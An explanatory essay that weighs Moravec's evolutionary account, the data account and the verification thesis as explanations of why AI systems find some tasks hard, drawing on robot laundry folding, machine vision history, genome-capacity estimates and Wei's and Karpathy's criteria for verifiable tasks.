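# Moravec's Paradox and the Verification Thesis: Two Explanations of Why AI Finds Some Tasks Hard

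## Why machines find some easy tasks hard and some hard tasks easy

Moravec's paradox is the observation that some tasks easy for people, such as seeing and handling objects, proved hard for machines, while some tasks hard for people proved easy. In summer 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 points out of 42, a gold-medal score, at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest very few adults could manage. (A model from the Chinese company RedNote got all 42 a year later, according to Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.) *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), published in December by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes robots attempting chores that most ten-year-olds could do, such as turning a key in a lock, pulling a sock inside out, washing a greasy pan and making a peanut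 butter sandwich. Although the company had collected hours of training data for these chores, its robots succeeded in only 52% of attempts on average.

The paradox is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec noted that computers could match adults at checkers and intelligence tests relatively easily, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This gap had already appeared in the first robots with cameras. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalled that the reasoning programs of the early 1970s worked about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. Moravec's evolutionary account is that the longer natural selection has worked on a skill, the better people are at it and the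 harder it is to reproduce in a machine.

In 2025, the AI researchers Jason Wei and Andrej Karpathy proposed a rule, unrelated to evolution, about which tasks AI can easily learn. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* starts with tasks whose answers are far easier to check than to find, such as a sudoku. Karpathy's *Verifiability* starts with the idea that an AI system can practise a task if some automatic process can reward each attempt. Both arrive at what can be called the verification thesis, which holds that how easy it is to train AI on a task depends on how easily and reliably its results can be checked.

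Laundry folding makes it hard to accept both explanations. One of Wei's examples of something easy to check is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but which any layperson can check quickly. A folded shirt looks like an even clearer case, since a person can judge it at a glance. Folding should therefore have been an early success under the verification thesis, but it stayed hard for decades. Robots began to do it reliably only in 2026, when Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reported a robot that folded garments in unfamiliar homes in 99.1% of 785 attempts. The verification thesis doesn't seem to fit this long wait, while Moravec's account does, because seeing and handling objects are evolutionarily old skills.

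The conflict may be only apparent, depending largely on what "easy to check" means. A human check is a person's judgement that a result is right, such as a glance at a folded shirt. It may be quick, but it takes labour each time. An automatic check is a program that judges results without a person, so developers can score millions of attempts. Sunday used human checks, which took more work than a glance. One trained annotator graded each fold, a second reviewed the grade, and a review lead settled the differences. Even at five seconds a look, one person would need nearly 1,400 hours to check a million folds, which is most of a working year. Folding takes time too. Sunday's robot needed a median of two minutes and 13 seconds for a successful fold, so a million of them would occupy a single robot for over four years, even if checking took no time or labour. It is not obvious whether the labour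 of checking or the time spent folding held robots back, or whether either did.

A third explanation, the data account, is that AI does well at tasks with many recorded examples and badly at tasks with few. Physical Intelligence accepts the evolutionary explanation for people but attributes the paradox in AI to scarce data. The web is full of text, but almost none of it describes how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody can put it into words.

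### Three ways a machine learns

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly running the network, measuring how far its output falls short, and adjusting each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the shortfall. Training methods differ mainly in where that measurement comes from.

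A network can learn from examples with the answer attached. People label thousands of photographs "cat" or "chair", the network predicts a label for each, and the training program compares the prediction with the correct label. Robots can learn from recordings similarly. A person steers a robot's arms through a chore, and the recording pairs each camera image with the movement the person made next. The network then learns to produce that movement when it receives a similar image. Training a system to copy recorded demonstrations is called imitation learning. It doesn't require a theory of how to fold or scrub, which people don't have. But someone has to spend time on every example, and a system that only copies is unlikely to become better than the people it copies. Karpathy counts imitation among the weaker means of training.

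Raw data can also contain the answers a network needs for training. For example, a network can be trained to predict the next word in a sentence from a web page. The page already contains that word, so nobody has to label anything, and any available text can serve as an exercise. The same method works for predicting a missing patch of a photograph or the next frame of a video. A network has to learn some chemistry to predict the next word of a chemistry lesson well.

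Developers use prediction mainly for pretraining, a first stage in which a network trains on a large, general collection of examples before training on a particular task. Pretraining can use other methods too, and robot companies also pretrain on recorded human movements. Pretraining gives the network a prior, meaning whatever a learner brings to a task before practising it. A baby gets its prior from evolution. A good prior can determine whether a learner learns the task at all. Physical Intelligence tested this on its household chores. Its own model, pretrained on a wide range of robot data, got 72% of the way through a chore on average. A standard model without the robot pretraining got 9% of the way and completed none of the chores.

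Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which attempts that score well become more likely. Moravec sketched a version in 1991, with a kitchen robot that can chop beef with either hand. The robot keeps a number for each option. Whenever it bangs its elbow while chopping with the right hand, the number for that hand drops, and after enough bangs the robot uses the left, without being shown what to do. For a language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, an attempt might be several pages of work on a mathematics problem, which scores one if the final answer is right and zero if it is wrong.

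The verifier is whatever performs the check. It may be a proof checker, a software test suite, a sensor, a person, or a model trained to estimate what a person would think. Since the learner copies no one, it can in principle surpass the best human performers. But a learner that fails every time gets the same score every time and has nothing to learn from. This is one reason developers usually pretrain first, since a decent prior produces the first few successes. According to Karpathy's account of 2025, excerpted in Willison (2025), reinforcement learning against automatic checks became the major new stage in training language models that year.

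The data account concerns the supply of examples, whether labelled, recorded or raw. The verification thesis concerns the verifier. The evolutionary account concerns the prior, since people bring an enormous one to handling a crumpled shirt and a machine has to get it from somewhere else. A modern system may depend on examples, a verifier and a prior together, so its success at a task does not by itself favour any one explanation.

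### Two questions that people often run together

The question "Why is this hard for AI?" can mean at least two things. It can be about why tasks rank differently in difficulty for machines than for people, or about why machines improve faster at some tasks than at others.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, illustrates how the order of difficulty differs between people and machines. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Machines could do the multiplication in the 1950s but didn't match people at picking out the cats until the 2010s. Explaining this difference requires an account of both machines and people, because the puzzle lies in the comparison. The question of pace concerns only machines, and would remain even if nobody had ever tried to multiply numbers in their head.

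An account may explain what people find easy without explaining what machines find easy, or the reverse. Suppose Moravec was right about natural selection. That would explain why finding cats feels effortless to people, and why early researchers underrated the problem. But Narayanan (2026) points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that machines got much better at recognising objects around 2012, and the evolutionary age of eyesight does not obviously explain why this didn't happen a decade earlier. The verification thesis might predict perfectly which tasks machines learn fast, but it would still leave the paradox unexplained, because it contains no claim about what people find easy. It would be just as consistent with a species that proved theorems effortlessly and needed years of schooling to pick up a cup. The data account has a similar gap unless someone adds a claim about where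 people get their own data.

Narayanan argues that researchers notice the paradox because they discuss a skewed set of tasks. Some tasks, such as playing tic-tac-toe or telling how bright a picture is, are easy for both people and machines, so nobody writes papers about them. Others, such as predicting stock prices, are hard for both. Without those two groups, the remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so difficulty will look reversed whether or not it is reversed for tasks in general. Erdil makes the more modest claim that difficulty for people is at best weakly related to difficulty for machines. That still calls for an explanation, though perhaps a less dramatic one than the word "paradox" suggests.

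The pace of progress varies within fields as well as between them. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the best systems on a set of robot-control benchmarks. By its measure, relative capability grew 2.4-fold in the twelve months to August 2026 and then more than ninefold in the next three months. Neither the evolutionary age of grasping nor how easily a person can judge it by eye changed between August and November, so something else must have.

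### Four questions to put to each case

Six skills with quite different histories make a reasonable test of the three explanations: recognising objects in photographs, walking and running, working with the hands, proving theorems, conversing and writing, and solving visual puzzles. The same four questions apply to each skill.

1. How old is the skill in evolution? The evolutionary account needs an answer that does not depend on how hard the skill turned out to be for machines, or it becomes circular. Many skills are also mixtures. No ancestor folded shirts before there was cloth, but gripping, feeling a slip and following a moving edge with the eyes are all very much older than shirts.

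2. Who can check the result, and at what cost? The cost includes labour, delay and error. Wei's example of a bad case is a new diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. The answer can also change over time, when somebody writes a test suite or builds a sensor that does what only a person could do before.

3. How many recorded examples exist, in a form that a machine can use? People wrote the text on the web for their own reasons, and AI developers found it lying there. Robot data takes deliberate effort. The research project Open X-Embodiment pooled more than a million recorded robot movements from 22 types of robot, according to The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), and even then a movement that suits one robot's hands and joints may not suit another's.

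4. What changed shortly before machines succeeded? The age of a skill cannot be the answer, but a new dataset, a new verifier, faster chips or a better training method could be. So could a better hand. Physical Intelligence did not attempt one of the hardest laundry tasks, hanging up a dress shirt that starts inside out, because its robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. Where several of these things changed within a year or two of each other, dates alone will not settle which one mattered, and it takes an experiment that removes one ingredient and keeps the rest.

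## Moravec's explanation: evolution and computing power

Moravec gave two explanations of why machines were so bad at seeing and moving. In 1976, while studying under the AI pioneer John McCarthy, he blamed slow computers. In 1988 he gave the evolutionary explanation, which is the famous one.

*The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) treats evolution as a reason for optimism about AI. Octopuses, crows and people evolved intelligence separately, so Moravec reasoned that it can't be very hard to produce. He thought researchers lacked computing power, and compared them to aircraft designers with weak engines, who could barely get off the ground however clever their designs, whereas with enough power even a roof shingle will fly.

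### How slow the computers were

Moravec's estimate starts from the eye. Layers of cells near the retina perform simple operations on a whole image at once, such as picking out edges or motion, and a computer program can perform the same operations. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so Moravec treated the image as a million pixels. The visual part of the cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one operation, which suggested a thousand operations per image. At ten images a second, that makes 10,000 operations on million-pixel images every second.

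The PDP-10 mainframe Moravec worked on needed at least ten seconds to perform one such operation on a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, even with carefully hand-written code. A full-sized image of a million pixels, about 16 times as many, would take 160 seconds. The gap between the eye and the machine was therefore 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. Moravec divided this by ten because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, then rounded the result down to 100,000 PDP-10s. He thought electronics could close the gap in a decade.

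McCarthy replied within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He granted that the shortest path to AI might well include a million-fold increase in computing power, but he saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level vision even with a billion-fold increase. He also thought that existing computers, programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision.

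One of McCarthy's objections used Moravec's own figures, by which fully processing one picture would take a thousand operations of 160 seconds each, or 160,000 seconds (just under two days). Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If slowness were the only problem, someone could have run the machine over a weekend and shown that it saw as well as a person, though more slowly, but nobody had a program that could do this.

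McCarthy was right about that, but the test leaves out how researchers find such a program. They needed computing power even more for finding it than for running it. Moravec expected faster machines to let researchers compare schemes that had previously run too slowly. The method that eventually worked on photographs was to train a neural network on examples, and at two days a picture, a single pass through a million photographs would take about 5,000 years.

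Moravec's predicted dates for computers matching the brain's power slipped, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In the mid-1970s he estimated that the whole brain performed about a trillion operations a second, and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could match that in ten years. By the end of the decade, with no such effort in sight, he was predicting twenty years. For *Mind Children* he recalculated from the retina, scaling up by the number of neurons, and got 10 trillion operations a second, which he expected in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead and got 100 trillion, which he expected in a $1,000 machine by about 2030. McCarthy, who reviewed the manuscript of *Mind Children* for its publisher, had stopped disputing the projections by 1986. *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986) calls them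 "rather dull, though not inaccurate".

Some of the history of AI supports Moravec's explanation. The computers available to AI researchers ran at about a million instructions per second for decades. They began to speed up around 1990 and were a hundred times faster by the middle of the decade, when robots started to manage long, fast drives that had been out of reach. Progress had also kept pace with hardware in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, but the economist Robin Hanson wondered how far the pattern extended. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) pointed out that many researchers had avoided those fields because the work needed so much computing power. They had chosen problems that they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge, and faster chips might do little for those.

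Moravec answered that computing power did determine the rate of progress under the conditions of the time. But he conceded that human intuition needs "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", which partly supports the data account, and that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received 100 trillion operations a second.

Researchers now have that much computing power and more. Erdil estimates that the brain performs between 100 trillion and 10,000 trillion operations a second, similar to a single H100, a chip that data centres use by the thousand. He also estimates that leading AI systems use more computation than a brain does, both in training and in operation. Yet in 2025 Physical Intelligence's robots still failed in nearly half their attempts at household chores. A lack of computing power explains much of why machine vision took so long to develop,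 but not why some tasks remained hard after researchers had enough of it.

### The evolutionary argument, step by step

Moravec argued that computers short of processing power could still be good at arithmetic, compared with people, because people are bad at it. The brain uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. Rewired as arithmetic circuits, those neurons would outperform an early computer by a factor of a million. The brain uses them much more effectively for vision, so a slow computer could beat a person at arithmetic while falling a million times short at sight. Moravec used evolution to explain why the brain is so much better suited to vision than to arithmetic.

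*Mind Children* begins by contrasting sensing and movement, which animals have been doing for hundreds of millions of years, with abstract thought, which Moravec took to be perhaps less than 100,000 years old. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador gives a similar timetable in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019). Vertebrates appeared about 500 million years ago, the basic layout of the neocortex (the brain's outer layer in mammals) was in place about 100 million years ago, and modern humans are only a few hundred thousand years old. Few people dispute this chronology, but it is hard to apply to tasks, because it dates animals and parts of the brain, and most tasks draw on old and new parts together.

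Moravec then assumes that a skill keeps improving for as long as natural selection works on it. But selection may barely improve a skill that makes little difference to survival, and a skill may reach the best available design early and then stop improving.

Moravec thought people misjudge how hard tasks are because conscious reasoning is only "the thinnest veneer of human thought", resting on much older knowledge that they use without noticing. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, wrote in 1986 that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought early researchers had flattered themselves by equating intelligence with whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging, such as chess and calculus, and overlooking abilities such as telling a cup from a chair. In 1994 the psychologist Steven Pinker described the main lesson of 35 years of AI research as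 "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

This is the most convincing part of the argument, and it may not depend on evolution. A reader of Erdil's essay suggested that walking and seeing feel easy because nobody remembers learning to do them in the first few years of life. Either account would explain why researchers in the 1950s expected vision to be simple.

Moravec's argument depends most on the step from "people are extremely good at this" to "this is hard to build". His 1976 essay contains a counterexample. Birds, bats and insects had been flying for a very long time, yet engineers far surpassed them within a few decades of the first aeroplanes. Zador makes the good point in reply that an aeroplane still can't dive into water for a fish or swoop silently on a mouse. A machine can often do a useful part of an old skill by other means, but matching the whole skill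 takes much longer, and natural selection has set a very high standard for seeing and handling objects. The step therefore holds in a weaker form. We can expect machines to be slow to equal people at old skills, but the argument doesn't establish how soon they will be good enough to pay for themselves.

Moravec concludes that abstract thought seems very difficult only because humans do it badly. His evidence included STRIPS, a program of the early 1970s that could plan how to stack blocks. But such programs worked only in small worlds with complete rules. Moravec told Hanson in 1998 that McCarthy and others had made "a giant mistake" in trying to get full intelligence by reproducing only the conscious surface of thought. If that is right, only a narrow part of reasoning was easy for machines.

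Five years before *Mind Children*, Allen Newell, who had built some of the first reasoning programs, called the idea a "myth". The passage, in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (Newell, 1983), offers no evidence against the idea but describes how it arose. Between about 1955 and 1965, the people trying to mechanise thought split into two camps. One wrote programs that manipulated symbols to work on games, puzzles and theorems. The other used networks and continuous quantities to try to recognise letters, speech and pictures. Each camp had picked tasks that suited its tools. The symbol camp, which kept the name "artificial intelligence", considered recognition rather trivial compared with problem-solving. In Newell's account, the myth arose in response, and held that higher reasoning was easy to automate, while recognition was the foundation of intelligence and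 very hard to automate.

Newell admitted to being a partisan in these disputes, and someone who had spent his career on symbolic AI might resent being told it was the easy part, but the history is still useful. In 1971 the main AI conference decided to stop accepting papers purely on pattern recognition. AI researchers spent years turning away people who studied vision, and were later surprised by how hard vision was.

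### Old, and strongly selected

Erdil keeps the evolutionary account but argues that a skill should be hard for AI to reproduce only if it is old and being better at it brought many more surviving offspring. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, but communication meets only the first. People have communicated in simple ways for a very long time, but being good at it gives an animal little advantage while the rest of its species is bad at it, so selection was weak until human culture began to develop quickly. This would explain why two computers can exchange information far faster than two people can talk.

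Strong selection in the distant past is difficult to observe, so Erdil proposes a sign of it in the present, which is that people should differ little in traits that have been under heavy selection. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as their neighbour's, but one mathematician may easily be ten times as productive as another. This would also explain why the paradox surprises people. They judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else, so they rank chess as harder than language and language as harder than controlling their muscles, which Erdil thinks is the reverse of the true order.

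The sign is hard to read in practice. One of Erdil's readers objected that Olympic gymnasts are far beyond anything most people could reach. Another replied that the fastest runners finish a marathon in about two hours, while an ordinary 30-year-old could walk it in about nine. That is a ratio of 4.5, and an ordinary chess player with 4.5 times as long to think would still lose to a champion. But marathon times and chess results have no common unit. Erdil also wants to compare people who have trained for equal times, but almost everyone has spent far longer walking than doing mathematics.

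Unlike Moravec, Erdil drew up a list of forecasts, published in December 2024. He expected AI to take over these kinds of work earlier than others:

- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and scientific research, including research on AI
- software engineering
- art that requires no physical skill, such as novels, musical composition and digital images
- large parts of senior management, at least the parts that managers can do remotely.

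Erdil expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later, because their work demands dexterity. He did not think working in person was enough to protect a job, and he expected teaching and pharmacy to be easier to automate than plumbing. He expected legal and social obstacles and a severe lack of data to limit the automation of management, so that AI would make managers much more productive but they would keep their titles.

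Mathematics and software are poor tests of which explanation is right, because both are recent in evolutionary terms and easy to check automatically. Software also has many recorded examples, which Erdil counted in its favour too. Novels and management are better tests, because Erdil predicted early automation where the verification thesis predicts slow progress. A novel takes hours to read, and good readers disagree about it. A chief executive's decision may take years to show its effects, and nobody can run the company again with a different decision. The outcome of the forecast about novels is covered with the evidence on writing.

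### What a genome can hold

Moravec wrote that the brain's sensory and motor regions encode a billion years of experience. A newborn can inherit that experience only through the genome, which is surprisingly small. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and takes two bits to record, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador rounds this up to a gigabyte. Erdil gives 400 megabytes without showing the calculation. One bit per base pair would give 375 megabytes, but one bit can distinguish only two letters, so 750 is the better figure.

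The brain has around 100 trillion connections between neurons. Storing the strength of each in one byte would take 100 terabytes, more than 130,000 times the capacity of the genome. Zador instead calculates the information needed to specify where each connection goes. Picking one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so 100 trillion connections need 3.7 quadrillion bits, or about 460 terabytes, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. (Zador puts the shortfall at a millionfold or more, which is a little high on these numbers.) The genome also has to specify the rest of the body, including the liver and skin. Erdil notes that people share a significant part of their genome with plants, which have no nerves.

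Evolution therefore can't have stored the finished wiring of an adult who sees well and catches balls. Erdil concludes that the genome specifies only the general layout of the brain, its method of learning, and some basic instincts, which may include built-in reward signals, and that the rest comes from experience. Babies provide some support for this, because they apparently have to learn even that unsupported objects fall, though this has been true throughout evolution. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview, the AI researcher Yann LeCun observes that most six-month-olds have not yet worked this out, while ten-month-olds have. Between those ages, babies in high chairs throw their toys on the floor and watch.

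Zador starts from the same shortfall but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. A colt walks within hours of birth and spiders can hunt from the start, so they have very little time to learn. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups fostered by another species still grow up to dig like their biological parents. Zador infers that most animal behaviour is innate. The genome can encode this behaviour because it specifies rules for wiring the brain rather than each connection. A single rule such as "join each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can describe a grid of any size.

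Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used artificial networks to test whether a short set of rules can hold a skill. They took a network that reads handwritten digits, with about 600,000 adjustable numbers, and a second network with about 2,000 to represent the genome. Given the labels of any two neurons in the large network, the small one outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, fitted the small one to the resulting connections, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the cycle. The rebuilt network read 94% of new digits correctly before any further training, compared with about 10% for a network with random connections and about 98% for a fully trained one. Shuffling the rebuilt connections reduced the score to chance, so the skill depended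 on how the connections were arranged.

A skill can therefore pass through a narrow channel, so it is too strong to say that only a method of learning can. But the compression in this test was only 322-fold. At 1,038-fold the score dropped to 79%, and a human genome would need a ratio in the hundreds of thousands. The inherited start also gave no help with pictures of clothing, which the network learned slightly more slowly than one starting from nothing. People, who need about a year to walk, probably fit Erdil's description better than colts do.

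The prior a person gets from evolution is therefore heavily compressed, which matters for Moravec's paradox. Zador adds that comparing a neural network's training with a child's learning alone is misleading. The network begins with almost nothing, so its training has to cover what evolution gave the child as well as what the child learns. On this view, a machine needs so many examples partly because they substitute for evolution, and a developer with enough data might make up for the lack of an evolutionary history.

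### How much a child sees

If people learn to see after birth, then on the data account seeing comes easily to them because they get an enormous amount of practice. LeCun has tried to estimate how much. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun took the optic nerve to carry about 20 megabytes a second, which comes to roughly 1,000 terabytes in total. The text used to train a large language model came to about 20 terabytes, a fiftieth as much, though a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read it.

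In 2026 LeCun gave a different comparison. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he told an audience in Paris that a four-year-old has taken in about 100 terabytes through vision, about the same amount as all the text on the internet. The child's total was no longer larger, mostly because the estimate of what the child sees was a tenth of the earlier one.

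Other estimates differ even more because they measure the signal at different places. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* traces that figure to the six million colour receptors of a single eye. The optic nerve, however, has only about a million fibres. *The restless brain* estimates that a million bits a second leave the retina and that only 10,000 reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives signals from the eye. Over 16,000 waking hours, these rates give the following totals.

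| Where the signal is measured | Bits per second | Total by age four |
|---|---|---|
| Receptors in one eye | 1 billion | 7,200 terabytes |
| Optic nerve, LeCun's earlier figure | 160 million | 1,150 terabytes |
| Vision, LeCun's figure of 2026 | about 14 million (implied) | 100 terabytes |
| Leaving the retina | 1 million | 7 terabytes |
| Reaching the visual cortex | 10,000 | 0.07 terabytes |

The largest total is 100,000 times the smallest, so it is unsettled whether a child has seen more than a chatbot has read. How well a learner uses its data also matters more than the volume. *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (2021) estimated how much everyday video the learning methods of that time would need to match people at recognising objects in photographs. Extrapolating from 54 days of video, it put the amount at between a million and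 a billion years, depending on the method, whereas a child needs only a few years. Even if the estimate was too high by a factor of a thousand, the child had a far better way of learning from the same kind of material, and that advantage has to come from the prior.

LeCun argues that text was so much easier because a network that predicts the next word can assign a probability to every word in the dictionary. No one knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and most of a frame's details are unpredictable anyway. As LeCun and Manyika discuss, learning by prediction therefore succeeded with text, although LeCun had spent a decade trying to make it work on video. The data account therefore needs to count only the examples from which an available method can learn.

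### Is there a paradox to explain?

Narayanan doubts that the pattern itself exists. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he points out that nobody has tested it. Testing it would require taking a fair sample of tasks, scoring how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plotting the results.

His picture of those results is a square divided into four quarters. Difficulty for people increases from left to right, and difficulty for AI from bottom to top. Football is at the top left, easy for people and hard for AI. Searching the web is at the bottom right, hard for people and easy for AI. Researchers are interested in the top-left tasks because people have shown they are possible, which makes them good tests of progress, and in the bottom-right tasks because they make useful products. The tasks at the bottom left (easy for both) and the top right (hard for both) drop out of the discussion.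 If each quarter held a hundred tasks, difficulty for people would be unrelated to difficulty for AI. But among the two hundred tasks left after the omission, every task that is easy for people would be hard for AI, and every task that is hard for people would be easy for AI.

The argument is sound, so no list of striking examples can establish the paradox as a general law, but it doesn't show that the law is false. It's also unclear what a fair sample of tasks would be, since anyone can change the count by dividing one task into fifty smaller ones. The argument doesn't undermine the more modest claim that machines failed for decades at some things toddlers do, and that the people building them had not expected this.

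Tasks can leave the top-right corner. Narayanan's examples in that corner include predicting stock prices, identifying hit songs, reading undeciphered ancient scripts and building a Dyson sphere, a vast shell to collect a star's energy. In October 2026 the news agency AFP reported, in *‘Mixed feelings’*, that people using general-purpose AI models had solved dozens of historical ciphers that autumn. The ciphers had been hard for people and for earlier machines, and they now belong at the bottom right.

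Ciphers differ from unknown scripts, though, because a cipher usually disguises a message in a language that scholars can read. They can recognise a correct solution when the gibberish turns into sensible French. With an unknown script, nobody may know the language or what sounds the signs stand for, and there may be too little writing to rule out a wrong guess. The cipher results show that the corner is not permanent, but they don't refute Narayanan's example.

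Narayanan's other examples are hard for reasons that have little to do with how minds work. Traders who discover a pattern in stock prices trade on it until it disappears. Whether a song becomes a hit depends partly on what people hear others playing. A Dyson sphere would need more material than anyone can move. Narayanan also includes the NP-complete problems, a large family of puzzles that mathematicians have strong reasons to think no computer can solve quickly in every case. Sudoku on grids of any size is one of them. Its solutions are quick to check, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone can find them.

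Narayanan's main objection to the evolutionary account itself is that reasoning may not be a separate skill. Moravec said that reasoning rests on older sensory and motor knowledge. If so, Narayanan suggests, perhaps nobody can build a system that reasons without that knowledge. Programs like STRIPS would then have looked capable only because stacking blocks needs no common sense. The olympiad medals of 2025 count against a strong version of this objection, since the systems that won them had never handled physical objects. Narayanan could reply that they had trained on the writing of people who had, and that a competition problem, like chess, is a closed domain with fixed rules.

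Narayanan also discusses computer vision, which was once the standard example of a skill that AI found hard because it was old in evolutionary terms. People stopped using the example after the advance of 2012. Narayanan says the main scientific ideas behind that advance dated from the 1980s, and that it was delayed largely because graphics chips weren't yet available and then because no one had thought of using them. This history fits poorly with the evolutionary explanation Moravec gave in 1988, but it strongly supports his 1976 argument about computing power.

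Narayanan's practical objection is that belief in the paradox leads people to expect superhuman reasoning at any moment and to be complacent about robots. His warning about robots was timely, because Sunday's robot was folding laundry in strangers' homes the same year. His doubts about reasoning are harder to assess because he exempts closed domains, where most of the clear successes have come.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* suggests that two non-biological factors limit AI reasoning. One is missing knowledge, since reasoning can't make up for what medicine has yet to discover. The other is the lack of a verifier. A chess program can play millions of games and immediately learn who won each one, but no one can write millions of legal arguments and quickly learn which were good.

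## The verification thesis: what can be checked is learned first

The idea that a machine needs a way to check its own work is much older than the posts by Wei and Karpathy. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, wrote two short notes about it on consecutive days in November 2001. In *Verification, The Key to AI*, Sutton (2001) proposed that a machine can build up and keep knowledge only to the extent that it can check that knowledge itself.

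Sutton objected to large hand-built databases of facts. If someone typed in "birds have wings", the system couldn't check whether this was true, so people had to find and fix every mistake. Such a database could never grow beyond what people could monitor. Chess programmers had already faced this problem. Many early programs contained rules about which moves suit which positions, and as programmers added more, the rules interfered with each other unexpectedly. Programs that searched ahead soon beat them, because searching shows whether a move leads to a good position. Even the chess computer Deep Blue could check only part of its knowledge. It couldn't search to the end of a game, so it scored positions with a formula that people had tuned and that it never tested. By contrast, TD-Gammon, a champion backgammon program, improved its own scoring formula.

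Karpathy used an idea similar to Sutton's principle, which was about keeping knowledge correct, to forecast which work computers will take over. In the 1980s, he argues, the best predictor was whether someone could specify a task as explicit rules, as with typing or bookkeeping. Neural networks removed that limit, because training can find a program that nobody could write by hand, provided that something scores the results. He argues that the best predictor now is whether a task can be verified. Wei made the strongest version of the claim in July 2025 and called it "verifier's law". It holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

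### What makes a task verifiable

Wei breaks verifiability down into five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | A task that meets it | A task that fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees on what a good solution is | Sudoku | Writing a short story |
| Fast to verify | A check takes a few seconds | A competition maths problem, with the answer key to hand | Inventing a healthy diet, which takes years to test |
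| Scalable to verify | Many checks can run at the same time | Writing code that computers can test in parallel | Making soup for one chef to taste |
| Low noise | The score closely follows the quality of the solution | Packing 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger one | Recommending worthwhile videos, scored by viewing time |
| Continuous reward | The check can rank different solutions to one problem | Making a program run faster | Answering a yes-or-no question |

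The hexagon puzzle is Wei's example of a problem that meets all five conditions. It suits AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. The video example comes from Karpathy, who lists viewing time, along with mathematics and code, among the things AI quickly gets good at. A computer can measure viewing time perfectly, but viewing time is a poor guide to whether a video was worth watching.

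Agreement about the truth is a matter of degree. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that when people disagree about the right answer, different judges score the same answer differently, and it proves that no fixed check can then be perfectly accurate. The time before an outcome is known varies even more. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats this delay as a cost of automating a task, and for an error in code the delay can be milliseconds.

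Wei admits that most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, fail the fifth condition, because an answer is either right or wrong. He suggests averaging scores over many problems. That gives a finer ranking of AI systems, but it doesn't show which of two wrong answers to the same problem was closer to correct.

Karpathy's three conditions are about whether an AI system can practise a task:

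- **Resettable:** the learner can start again. A computer can restore a chessboard instantly, but a robot can't unfry an egg.
- **Efficient:** the learner can make many attempts. A sum takes a fraction of a second, while a field of wheat usually gives one harvest a year.
- **Rewardable:** an automatic process can score any attempt. A test suite can do this for a program, but nothing comparable exists for a letter of condolence.

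The first two items on Karpathy's list are about attempting the task, whereas Wei's list is about checking the result. This difference matters for robots because an excellent automatic judge of folded shirts could meet most of Wei's conditions, but the robot would still have to crumple the shirt before each new attempt.

### Why a glance is hard to automate

*Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) defines a verifier as a procedure that takes a problem and a proposed solution, always finishes, and returns 1 if the solution is valid and 0 if it isn't. A machine needs a procedure this definite to verify perception, even though perception seems easy to verify because people do it without effort.

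In the earlier of his two notes, Sutton (2001) explains why this is difficult with ordinary objects. The statement "there is a book on the table" is easy to make but hard to test, because a machine would need to know what it should see and what its fingers should feel as it picked the book up. Sutton thought that even a small part of this would be very complex to express. Robots of the time could recognise doorways, but if one failed to get through a "doorway", it did not treat the failure as evidence that it had been wrong. It would repeat the mistake until a person corrected it. Sutton's remedy was to define things by what the robot could do with them. For example, a robot with a routine for sitting down could test its chair detector by trying to sit.

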